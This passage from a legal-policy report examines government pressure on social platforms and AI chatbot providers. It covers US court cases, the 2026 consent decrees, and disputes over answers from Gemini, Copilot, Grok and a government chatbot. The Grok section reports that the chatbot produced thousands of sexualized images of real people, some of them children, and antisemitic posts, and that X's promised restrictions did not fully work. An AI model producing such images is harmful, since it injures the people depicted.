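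Courts commonly weigh four factors: the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the message referred to adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, a May 2024 Supreme Court decision, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called such considerations "helpful guideposts." To illustrate the factor of regulatory power, she compared a stern letter to a local New York group from the federal prosecutor in Manhattan with one from a school board in another state.

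#### NRA v. Vullo

The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through Lockton, Chubb and Lloyd's of London. One policy, Carry Guard, violated New York law by covering people who injured or killed someone with a gun even if they had acted criminally. Maria Vullo, who ran the state's insurance and banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, began investigating in October 2017. In February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo met Lloyd's executives that month and told them she was less interested in their other violations so long as they stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their ties to the NRA. The three companies later admitted violations. Lockton paid a fine of $7 million, Chubb $1.3 million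 and Lloyd's $5 million.

The Second Circuit at first ruled for Vullo, finding that her letters had a "nonthreatening tone" and that she was doing her job. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that officials may criticize a group as forcefully as they like but may not use state power to punish or suppress its speech. A plaintiff has to allege conduct that, in context, a reasonable person could understand as a threat of official punishment meant to suppress the plaintiff's speech, and the NRA had done so. The Court also held that it didn't matter that the insurance was illegal, or whether the offer to Lloyd's was called a threat or an inducement. That last point could be important for AI companies, since officials can offer them contracts as well as threaten them.

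The justices assumed that the NRA's allegations were true, so nobody has proved that Vullo made the offer. Nobody will in this case, because the Second Circuit held on remand, in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025), that she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages suits unless earlier cases had made it clear that their conduct was unlawful. In some earlier cases, officials had pressed the speaker, such as a filmmaker whom police and FBI agents visited at home. In Bantam Books and Okwedy, they had pressed a conduit, a company that carried the speech. Vullo had pressed insurers to stop writing policies, which isn't speech, and the court found that no case had clearly forbidden that. The judges added that they could hardly expect her to have known in 2018 that her conduct was unlawful, since they themselves had got the question wrong in 2022.

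On February 23, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again, with no noted dissent. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to take up NRA free speech case* described this as effectively the end of the lawsuit. The NRA, which had filed the suit in May 2018, won an important legal principle but no damages.

An official who pressed an AI provider about its answers would have a weaker immunity defense than Vullo had, because the provider would be either the speaker or the conduit, and the law on both is old. The defense might be stronger if courts decide that a chatbot's output isn't speech. An official who pressed the provider's bank or cloud-computing supplier would be in a position closer to Vullo's, but officials have had notice since 2024 that this can also be unlawful.

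### Murthy v. Missouri

In 2021, Biden White House officials repeatedly wrote to Facebook about false claims regarding Covid vaccines. Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, sent an email with the subject line "You are hiding the ball." Andy Slavitt, an adviser on the pandemic, wrote that "internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." When Facebook declined to remove a popular video that questioned a vaccine and demoted it instead, Flaherty replied that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." In public, White House officials raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230.

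Other agencies took a milder approach. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged examples of misinformation and answered the platforms' questions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded reports of false election posts and usually stated that it would take no action whatever the platform decided.

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued federal agencies and officials. On July 4, 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal judge in western Louisiana, barred several agencies and scores of officials from urging, encouraging, pressuring or inducing platforms to remove protected speech. The order was broad enough to prohibit ordinary persuasion. The Fifth Circuit appeals court narrowed it to coercion and "significant encouragement" and dropped some agencies from it. The Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case, then reversed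 the Fifth Circuit's decision by six votes to three in June 2024.

#### Why the plaintiffs had no standing

Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) addressed only standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Standing was harder to show because private companies, which were not defendants, had restricted the plaintiffs' posts, and because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct rather than compensation for past harm. They therefore had to show a substantial risk that, in the near future, at least one platform would restrict at least one plaintiff's speech because of what at least one of the government officials they had sued did.

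The Fifth Circuit had reasoned that because the government had pressed the platforms for years and the platforms had suppressed certain views, the pressure was at least partly responsible. Barrett rejected this as too general. The plaintiffs had to show that each official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's speech on that topic. Hardly any of their examples showed this.

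| Plaintiff | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Missouri and Louisiana | Facebook reduced the reach of a Louisiana legislator's post about children and the vaccine | A date, so the restriction may have come before the CDC's advice |
| Martin Kulldorff, a medical professor | Twitter and LinkedIn restricted his posts on natural immunity | The emails he cited were with Facebook, and the record shows no White House contact with LinkedIn |
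| Jim Hoft, who runs a news website | Twitter acted against a post about Hunter Biden | Twitter had applied its rule on intimate images, and Hoft's brother had written the post |
| Jill Hines, a health activist | Facebook restricted her pages and deleted one of her groups | Facebook had begun limiting her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacts |

Hines came closest to linking Facebook's restrictions to the government. In the spring of 2021 a White House official suggested that Facebook stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation, and three months later Facebook deleted one of her groups. But Facebook had replied that it no longer recommended any health groups, and the official had asked about recommendations, not deletion. Barrett thought Hines might barely be able to trace one or two past restrictions to the government, but that wasn't enough because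 officials were sending few messages about Covid by the time she joined the suit in August 2022.

The plaintiffs argued that Facebook was still enforcing policies it had adopted under pressure. Barrett conceded that this might be true, but an order telling officials to stop applying pressure would not oblige Facebook to drop the policies. Facebook was still restricting Hines's posts in the spring of 2023, as the White House was winding down its Covid response.

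Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that Hines had proved enough and that the officials' conduct was "blatantly unconstitutional." He argued that platforms are easier to bully than newspapers because they depend on Section 230 and fear antitrust suits, which Mark Zuckerberg had called an "existential" threat to Facebook. He also cited a Facebook executive who said the company had removed posts suggesting that the virus leaked from a laboratory because "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more." This is much better evidence of causation than most of what the plaintiffs offered, but it concerned a policy, not a restriction on any of the plaintiffs.

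The two sides also disagreed about Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), in which several states challenged a plan to ask about citizenship on the census, arguing that fewer noncitizen households would respond. The Court let them sue although they couldn't say which households the question would deter. Alito saw no reason to demand more of Hines. Barrett replied that the evidence in the census case showed that the question itself lowered response rates, whereas Facebook had been restricting posts like Hines's before the White House got involved. So statistical evidence can establish causation without identifying each affected decision, as long as it separates the government's effect from what would have happened anyway.

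#### What the Court left open

The Court did not decide whether anyone had coerced Facebook. In footnotes, Barrett declined to express a view on the Fifth Circuit's test and wrote that many of the trial judge's findings appeared to be "clearly erroneous." For example, he had treated a Twitter portal as a channel for censorship requests, but Twitter had mentioned it in reply to a complaint about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

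The four factors would probably have made this a close case. The tone was angry, and Slavitt's remark about options hinted at consequences. The White House can't amend Section 230 without Congress, but an antitrust case is a more realistic danger. Facebook's reaction fits either account, since it apologized and promised tougher policies but also declined to remove posts that didn't break its rules. *The Jawboning Cases End with a Bang Disguised by a Whimper*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes a test that considers the threat, the official's authority to justify it, and the official's power to carry it out. That test would make Vullo's case easy, since she could fine the insurers herself, but would leave it unclear whether the emails to Facebook were coercive.

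### The 2026 settlements

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the government stopped defending the officials. Two plaintiffs left the case because they had taken jobs in his administration, Jay Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Kulldorff in the health department. On March 23, 2026, the remaining parties signed a settlement for Judge Doughty's approval, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026) reports that he signed it.

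The Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* binds the Surgeon General's office, the CDC and CISA for ten years. They may not threaten social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove or reduce protected speech, and they may not unilaterally direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions. The prohibition covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube. For the plaintiff states, Missouri and Louisiana, it covers only the official speech of their officials and agencies. The agencies may still give platforms information and tell them that a post is wrong, as long as they make no threat.

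The list doesn't include the White House, whose emails were at the center of the case, or the FBI. A separate paragraph sets out the principle that the government as a whole may not threaten platforms in this way, but the court can enforce only the paragraphs about the three agencies. A plaintiff who suspects a violation must first give the agency at least 15 business days to fix it. After that, the court can at most declare the agency's statement void and order the agency to retract it. It can't impose a fine or order a platform to restore a post.

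Supporters described the decree in much broader terms. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* presents it as barring the federal government from forcing companies to censor "the speech of the American people." *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, leads with the claim that the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans. Schmitt had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general.

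DiResta's *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (Lawfare, 2026) replied that a settlement is a contract and proves nothing about who was right. She argued that the usual logic of compromise didn't apply because by 2026 the government wanted to lose. DiResta has a stake in the dispute, since she used to work at the Stanford center that helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, whose reports to Twitter came up in the case. But the settlement's text mostly supports her. It lists the claims about Covid, the Hunter Biden laptop and the 2020 election as things the plaintiffs *alleged*, and the parties agreed that signing was no admission "except as stated explicitly." The settlement's supporters can point to one phrase that assumes the censorship happened. The introduction quotes Trump's executive order accusing the Biden administration of censorship,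 and the parties then explain that they are settling "to prevent such censorship from recurring." But both sides shared that view by then, and no court tested it.

The decree will still bind the three agencies under later presidents, and the Washington Post's editorial board praised it as an example for future litigants to cite. It does nothing directly for AI, because no chatbot is among the five services it covers. If the CDC threatened OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells Jill Hines about vaccines, she couldn't use the decree to stop it.

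#### The Daily Wire decree

The government settled a related suit in April 2026. The conservative outlets The Daily Wire and The Federalist, together with Texas, had sued the State Department over its Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. The center had funded or promoted two organizations, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, that also rated the plaintiffs as unreliable sources. The plaintiffs said the ratings cost them advertising. NewsGuard said no State Department money had paid for its ratings of American outlets, and the plaintiffs replied that the center had advertised the company's work as a whole. The case survived a motion to dismiss but settled before the court ruled on the merits.

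According to DiResta, this decree is broader than the one in Missouri v. Biden. Until January 31, 2036, the State Department may not use, fund, recommend or promote tools intended to suppress, demonetize, downgrade or "fact-check" the protected speech of Americans or American media. It must train staff in 2030 and 2035 and send the media plaintiffs a compliance letter every year. The decree still allows tools aimed at foreign threats. Congress had already ended the center's funding in late 2024, and the department closed its successor office in April 2025, so the decree mainly limits future offices. It is also more relevant to AI. The plaintiffs could plausibly invoke it if the department paid a company to build a model that downgrades American news sites, but a diplomat's complaint about a chatbot's answer would fall outside the terms DiResta describes.

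### When officials take credit

Weeks after the Justice Department signed the Missouri settlement, a judge found that the department's former head had probably coerced platforms. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland," about the activities of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police. Around October 14, 2025, Facebook disabled the group and told her that it had repeatedly broken the company's Community Standards. Under the reasoning in Murthy, that notice would normally have been a serious obstacle to suing the government, because Facebook appeared to be applying its own rules.

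But Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, posted on October 14 that Facebook had removed a large group "following outreach" from the Justice Department. Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, thanked the department for the removal. Earlier that month, Apple had removed several apps for reporting ICE activity, including Eyes Up, whose maker sued with Rosado. Bondi told Fox News that her department had contacted Apple "demanding" that it remove another of the apps, ICEBlock, and that Apple had done so. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes these statements from the opinion of Judge Jorge Alonso, who decided the case in April 2026. *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (Calvert, 2026) observes that if the ruling stands, Bondi and Noem will have practiced the kind of jawboning that Trump condemned on his first day back in office.

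On May 5, Alonso issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The *Order Granting Planitiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* bars the defendants from demanding that Facebook suppress Rosado's group "or continue to suppress" it, and from pressuring Facebook to do so. The quoted words cover a restriction already in place, which addresses part of the problem that defeated Hines. But the order binds only the officials, so Facebook can still decide whether to restore the group.

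Rosado shows that plaintiffs can meet the Murthy standard. It also suggests that officials can avoid creating evidence for plaintiffs by not boasting about the pressure they apply. Alito warned in 2024 that a sufficiently sophisticated campaign "may get by."

### What a chatbot user would have to prove

Suppose a teacher in Ohio asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about a cabinet secretary. The chatbot refuses, and she suspects that the secretary's staff asked the company for this. To get an order against them she would have to show:

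1. *An injury of her own.* A saved copy of the exchange might be enough. The Murthy plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear other people, and Barrett rejected that as "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over anyone's post. She contrasted it with the professors in an earlier case who had invited a particular foreign speaker whom the government then kept out. The teacher asked for a particular poem, so her position is closer to theirs.
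2. *A particular official who pressed this provider on this topic before the refusals began.* She wouldn't normally know of any such call. Plaintiffs can usually demand emails only after they have shown a judge enough to keep the case going, and the Missouri plaintiffs started from officials' public statements.
3. *That the pressure caused the refusal.* The provider may have had a rule against mocking real people all along, or the model may have picked up the habit from its training data.
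4. *That it is likely to happen again because of the official.* If the staff made one call in March and the teacher sues in August, she is in the same position as Hines.
5. *That an order against the official would help.* The company could keep the refusal as its own policy.

On causation the teacher might do better than Hines, because nobody can rerun Facebook's decision about an old post without the government's emails, whereas anyone can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times. If researchers had tested the model before and after the call, she could compare the refusal rates. Let r₀ be the rate before and r₁ the rate after. If the change caused refusals and prevented none, the share of later refusals that would not otherwise have happened is

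(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

Suppose the model refused 5% of such requests before the call and 45% afterward. The increase then accounts for 40 of every 45 later refusals, or about 89%, and very probably for hers. If the model had already refused 30%, the increase would account for 15 of every 45, or 33%, and her request would more likely have been refused anyway. This comparison resembles the evidence on response rates that satisfied the Court in the census case. She would still need a document, a witness or a boastful post to connect the increase to the call. Somebody would also need to have measured the refusal rate before the call, when nobody had a reason to suspect anything.

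The fifth requirement may be harder for her to meet than it was for Hines. Facebook could have dropped a Covid rule by telling its moderators to stop enforcing it. A company that trained a model to avoid jokes about the secretary might have to retrain it. Until it did, the refusals would continue after the staff stopped calling, even if nobody at the company still wanted them.

If she sought damages for the one refusal, she would not have to show that future harm was likely. Barrett noted that for compensation the cause of the past injury would be "the whole ball game." But damages for a refused poem would be small, and the official could plead qualified immunity. If the official is federal, her suit would probably fail at an earlier stage, because in Egbert v. Boule (2022) the Supreme Court declined to allow damages suits against federal officers for retaliating against speech.

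### What changes when the provider sues

A provider that sues over a threat sent to it directly avoids most of these problems. It has the letter, so it knows who wrote it and when. It doesn't have to prove how another company reacted, because the threat is aimed at the provider. An order withdrawing the threat would remove the injury. The four companies that Missouri's attorney general wrote to about their chatbots' rankings of presidents would have had these advantages if they had sued.

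A provider can also sue after being punished. The Second Circuit distinguished coercion, which tries to change future conduct, from retaliation, which punishes past speech. A retaliation plaintiff must show that protected speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the punishment, and the official can respond that the punishment would have happened anyway. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is closer to a retaliation case than to Murthy.

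NewsGuard, the rating company in the Daily Wire case, is suing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, over both direct and indirect pressure. It is challenging the FTC's demands for its documents and a condition the FTC placed on a merger of advertising groups, which NewsGuard says keeps the groups from using its ratings. The merger condition acts on NewsGuard's customers, as Vullo's alleged deal acted on the NRA's insurers, but it is in a published order, so NewsGuard doesn't need leaked emails to connect the government to its customers' actions.

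Relying on providers to sue works only if they are willing to. Facebook had the emails, the lawyers and a much simpler claim than Hines, but instead of suing, it told Flaherty "we obviously have work to do to gain your trust." In Bantam Books the distributor also gave in, but the publishers could sue because their titles were on the commission's list. When a chatbot stops writing poems about a cabinet secretary, there is no equivalent publisher that could sue. The proposed JAWBONE Act is partly meant to make it easier to sue over this kind of pressure.

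## Government demands over particular chatbot answers and images

Most of what the public knows about state pressure on AI providers comes from a few cases in which officials openly objected to something a chatbot had produced. Several of these cases involved Grok, which posts its replies on a social network, so some of the demands looked much like ordinary orders to remove posts.

### Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi

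In February 2024 a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether the policies of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, were fascist. Gemini replied that some experts thought so. IndianStartupNews' *How Gemini AI sparked tensions between Google and the Indian government* reports that Gemini was more neutral or evasive about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, and that the comparison spread on X. One user accused Google of training Gemini to treat Americans, American allies and everyone else differently.

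That is a complaint about neutrality in the sense used here, and the screenshots support it. But they show only one answer per leader, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If Gemini gave the damaging answer about Modi only once in 50 tries and 200 people asked, the chance that at least one of them got it would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and that person would have the most reason to post a screenshot.

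Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior IT minister, replied on X on February 23, tagging Google and his ministry. Deccan Herald's *Journalist alleges bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi* (2024) quotes him as calling the answers "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and of several provisions of the criminal code. afaqs!'s *Centre to send notice to Google regarding Gemini's 'illegal' responses* reported, citing The Indian Express, that the government would send Google a formal notice.

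The legal threat was that Google could lose its safe harbor and be prosecuted. Rule 3(1)(b) lists content that intermediaries must tell their users not to post, so it is a rather poor fit for an answer that Google's own model wrote. Google still had reason to take the threat seriously, because it also runs YouTube in India.

On March 1, weeks before a general election, India's IT ministry sent AI companies and platforms an advisory. *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), by the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, links the advisory to the Gemini answer. The ministry told companies not to permit "any bias or discrimination" or any threat to the integrity of the election. They also had to label AI output, embed identifying data in it, report back on what they had done, and get government permission before offering undertested models in India. On March 15,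 the ministry issued a replacement advisory that dropped the permission requirement but kept the wording on bias.

Neither advisory defined bias. A cautious company could have measured how its model treated different parties, but stopping the model from discussing the election would have been much cheaper.

Google said that it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini might be unreliable on politics and current events. On March 12 it announced that Gemini would decline many questions about the Indian election. The minister's complaint probably led Google to fix the particular answer, since Google's statement was a response to the dispute. The broader refusal would probably have come anyway, because Google had announced in December 2023, two months before the Modi answer, that it would restrict election questions in its chatbot during 2024, initially with the American elections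 in mind.

### Missouri's letters over a ranking of presidents

The Missouri letters of July 2025 began with a test by a free-speech nonprofit, which asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Bailey (2025), in a letter to Microsoft signed by his acting chief of staff, wrote that three of the six had put Trump last, including Microsoft's Copilot, and that one had refused to answer. But the Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. If only three chatbots ranked Trump last, at least one of these accounts is wrong, and Microsoft may have received a legal demand over an answer that Copilot never gave.

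Bailey considered the ranking false because Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states, has Jewish relatives and supports Israel. *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, from the Jewish news agency JTA, reports that the chatbots cited the word "shylock," an antisemitic slur Trump had used, and Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist he once had dinner with. People differ on how much weight to give Trump's policy toward Israel and how much to give his language and company, so the ranking is an opinion, and it is hard to see how a court could find it false.

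In the letter, Bailey asked whether Microsoft had ever had a policy of treating people differently because of their politics, and whether it had reason to believe its algorithms did so in practice. He also wanted all records on the training data, weighting and design that had led to Trump's unfavorable ranking. He asked for "voluntary compliance," and for notice if the answers would take longer than 30 days.

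One of the two legal threats behind this request was the letter's warning that Microsoft might lose the "safe harbor" that federal law gives to "neutral publishers." Section 230 has no neutrality condition, and it probably doesn't cover text that a company's own model writes, so the threat was weak. Bailey's press release described the law more accurately, distinguishing services that host other people's content from those that create their own.

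The other threat was the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, which prohibits false advertising and other deceptive business practices. Bailey argued that the companies advertise their chatbots as neutral and factual, earn millions of dollars from people in Missouri and then give them distorted answers. A state could reasonably sue a company that promised its chatbot treated both parties alike while paying raters to mark one of them down, because the company would be misdescribing its product. But Bailey's letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisement. It describes in his own words what people are "supposed to believe" about chatbots and offers one answer as evidence. A false-advertising case would also normally end with the company correcting its advertisement, whereas Bailey's complaint was that the ranking was wrong.

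First Amendment scholars had more fundamental objections. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago told Platformer that Bailey's authority to enforce consumer law doesn't allow him to threaten an investigation to change how a product ranks the president, citing NRA v. Vullo, the 2024 ruling on coercion. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous." She added that officials often send such letters without aiming to win in court, because the internal emails they obtain can embarrass a company into changing its policies.

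Bailey's choice of targets also weakens his argument. Grok was praising Hitler that same week, but Platformer noted that Bailey had sent nothing to its developer, xAI. An official mainly worried about antisemitic chatbots would probably have started with xAI.

OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or did not reply, and none of the companies publicly defended its right to publish whatever ranking of presidents its model produced. FIRE, a free-speech group that has filed a brief arguing that the First Amendment protects AI output, reports in *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* that no lawsuit followed and that Bailey has left office. FIRE is confident that the letters put considerable pressure on OpenAI to revise its answers. That's plausible, but no public evidence shows that any of the four companies changed the ranking or handed over documents.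 The nonprofit's test recorded only one round of answers, so it can't serve as a baseline for checking whether they changed.

### Turkey's order against Grok

Grok's insults to Turkish leaders came just after xAI updated it on July 6, 2025. According to Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk's Grok AI Chatbot for 'Insulting' President Erdoğan*, prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation late on July 7. The court issued its order on July 9. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) describes a block on some of Grok's content, and Global Voices found that people in Turkey could still use the chatbot, although Mediaite's headline calls the order a ban on Grok.

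Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, as is insulting the memory of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. These laws make neutrality difficult for a provider. A model that insults every leader equally readily on request breaks Turkish law, because that law gives the president special protection. The company can make its model gentler about Erdoğan than about other leaders, which is unequal treatment; make it gentler about everybody, which extends a Turkish rule to users in other countries; or leave the model unchanged and hide the offending posts in Turkey.

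The Turkish court order explains the blocked posts, but it may not have caused any change to the model. The statement from Grok's account promised action against hate speech and did not mention insults to a president. Grok's antisemitic posts in the same days had caused an international scandal, which gave xAI a strong reason to change the model regardless of the order.

Global Voices also asked Grok how it was handling the decision, and it answered that it was still available to Turkish users, "just with a bit more caution." Grok could easily have produced this apparent admission from the question and some news reports.

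### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to put real people in bikinis, lingerie and sexual poses. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* (2026) reports that Grok produced as many as 6,700 sexualized images in one 24-hour period. Some showed children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

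On January 2, India's IT ministry set the 72-hour deadline and threatened X's safe harbor. LiveLaw reports that the ministry also told X to suspend offending accounts and remove the unlawful images, and listed laws on obscenity, child protection and the indecent depiction of women under which X and its officers could face prosecution.

Indonesia and Malaysia went further and blocked Grok, the first countries to do so. Both said that pornographic material was unacceptable, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

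Britain and the European Union used slower procedures. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online-safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had done enough to protect people from illegal images. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block a site. On January 26, the European Commission announced an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

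X restricted Grok's image editing in stages. At first, it answered reporters' questions about the images only with "legacy media lies," according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). X then limited image editing to paying users, but TechSpot found that free users were blocked only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on the desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the app. DW reports that on January 14, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, and that X would stop all users from generating such images wherever they were illegal.

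The announcement was premature. The Washington Times (2026) found the next afternoon that free users could still alter images. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok's platform. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters found in tests that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users had told it that those people did not consent.

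The evidence that governments caused X's changes is better here than in the cases about political answers. X tied one of its restrictions to places where the images are illegal, so the law explains that restriction. An outsider could also confirm this by sending the same request from a country with such a law and one without. The worldwide limit on editing is harder to attribute, because within two weeks X faced pressure from India, Britain and California, two national blocks and a great deal of public anger. *Grok AI obscene content*, from the Indian news agency PTI, reports that X "accepted its mistake" after India's notice, but the source is the government that sent the notice.

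### What separates the images from the political answers

Grok's images are the strongest case for letting governments act urgently. Each one harms a particular person, who may be a child, and copies spread before any hearing could take place. At the peak rate of 6,700 a day, Grok would have made about 20,000 more images during the 72 hours India gave X. X's owner could have stopped the images on the first day, and the company's early replies to the press suggest that polite requests would not have been enough.

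The regulators that followed a full procedure have taken far longer. Ofcom reported in October, nine months after opening its investigation, that it was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding against X. The European investigation was also unresolved in early December, the week an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle, who thinks existing law should have been enough, points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the Digital Services Act mentioned Grok as a risk. She asks what will happen with more contested material if regulators can't get a result when the content is most clearly illegal.

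Indonesia and Malaysia acted quickly, but they did so by blocking the whole chatbot, including its lawful answers. Ofcom says it would not routinely seek to block a site, partly because of the effect on free expression, and British law sets a high bar for doing so.

The images differ from the political answers in several ways that matter for how much power officials should have, and the most important is who was hurt. In the image cases, officials were acting for private people, many of whom had no other way to stop the images. In the disputes over political answers, Chandrasekhar was defending his own prime minister, the Turkish authorities were defending their president, and Bailey, a state official, was defending a national leader of his own party. Officials defending their own leaders have a motive to see falsehood or insult in ordinary criticism.

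Compliance is also much easier to define for demands about images. A tester can check whether Grok will undress someone in a photograph, and X can fix the problem without taking a view on politics. There is no agreed position for Trump in a ranking on antisemitism, so a company that wanted to satisfy Bailey would have had to guess what he would accept.

The choice of legal ground also affects how much speech a government can restrict. British law makes it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without consent and, since February 6, to create or ask for one. Such a rule doesn't apply to a satirist who insults a minister in words. Indonesia, Malaysia and India relied at least partly on the broader grounds of pornography or obscenity, which can cover consensual or artistic material. Even a narrow rule can block an old form of satire. X's ban on showing real people in "bikinis, underwear,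 and similar attire" would also stop a cartoonish picture of a president in swimming trunks.

Officials use the same tools to make demands over political answers and over real harms. India's ministry threatened safe harbor over Grok's images, and Chandrasekhar's complaint had earlier put the same protection at risk over Gemini's answers. The review of Grok that the ministry demanded would work equally well against political answers. American attorneys general also write letters about real harms. In August 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published one in which 44 of them urged AI companies to see children "through the eyes of a parent, not the eyes of a predator."

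Bringing the complaint in open court is a partial remedy. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law, the same type of law Bailey cited, alleging that the company misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. The allegations may prove exaggerated, but OpenAI can answer them, a judge will decide whether they amount to deception, and the public can read the complaint. Bailey's letters offered none of this unless a company was willing to sue him.

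### When the government runs the chatbot

On September 29, 2026, Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal information and services. Asked whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it answered that official federal assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. Trump maintains that he won. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator, posted a screenshot and called the response "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration." No demand over the answer is publicly known.

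The next day the chatbot answered the same question by saying that it did not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, says it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The chatbot still contradicted Trump on other subjects, such as inflation, which he claimed was the worst ever under Joe Biden.

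The government did not need to make a legal threat, because it runs the service and can presumably have it changed like any other official website. The evidence is unusually clear, since the chatbot gave two different answers to the same question one day apart. A deliberate change seems the most likely explanation, but chatbot answers vary, and a contractor might have added a general rule against election questions without hearing from the White House. An easy test would be to ask who won in 2016 and 2024, when Trump did win. If the chatbot answers those questions but declines the one about 2020, the new rule is not neutral.

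### What case reports can show

These cases show that officials in several countries have objected to particular chatbot answers and threatened companies over them. They also show which legal powers officials invoke and how badly some of those powers fit chatbots. They are a poor guide to how often officials make such objections and threats, or how often companies give in.

The public cases are probably unrepresentative, because most were publicized deliberately. Bailey issued a press release and Chandrasekhar posted on X, so both wanted an audience. If an official phones a company about answers its chatbot gives in private, and the company agrees to the request, neither has a reason to tell anyone.

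Companies can look more resistant to government requests than they are, because agreements rarely become known, whereas officials often increase the pressure on a company by publicizing its refusal. If, hypothetically, officials made 100 requests and companies agreed to 80, the public might hear mostly about the 20 refusals.

| Company's response | Requests | Share that become public | Public cases |
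|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Refuses | 20 | 50% | 10 |

Someone counting only the public cases would conclude that companies agree 29% of the time (4 of 14), when the true figure is 80%. The bias could also run the other way. Journalists may prefer stories in which a company surrenders, and a company may keep quiet even about a refusal it is proud of, to avoid angering the official further. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without knowing about the private requests.

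Official inquiries can reveal some of these demands. Platformer reports that Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, subpoenaed 16 technology companies in March 2025 to learn whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. But a politician who collects such records can choose which to publish, and has more reason to look for requests made by the other party than by his own.

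A change that follows a demand is also weak evidence that the demand caused it. Google had already planned to limit election answers before the Modi dispute, and xAI was dealing with an antisemitism scandal when the Turkish court acted. A demand can have effects even if the disputed answer doesn't change. The company may quietly make its next model more cautious, or a competitor that never received a letter may do so after reading about one.

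The best-documented link between an official complaint and a change came from the British investigation, though it concerned pornographic posts on X rather than anything a chatbot said. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some of these posts had remained visible to users whose age X had not verified, and X changed its systems immediately after Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom has an interest in showing that its work gets results, but anyone with an unverified account can check whether the posts are still visible.

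The equivalent record for a political answer would include the text of the demand, the date the company received it, and the model's answers to a fixed set of questions before and after that date. No case here has all three.

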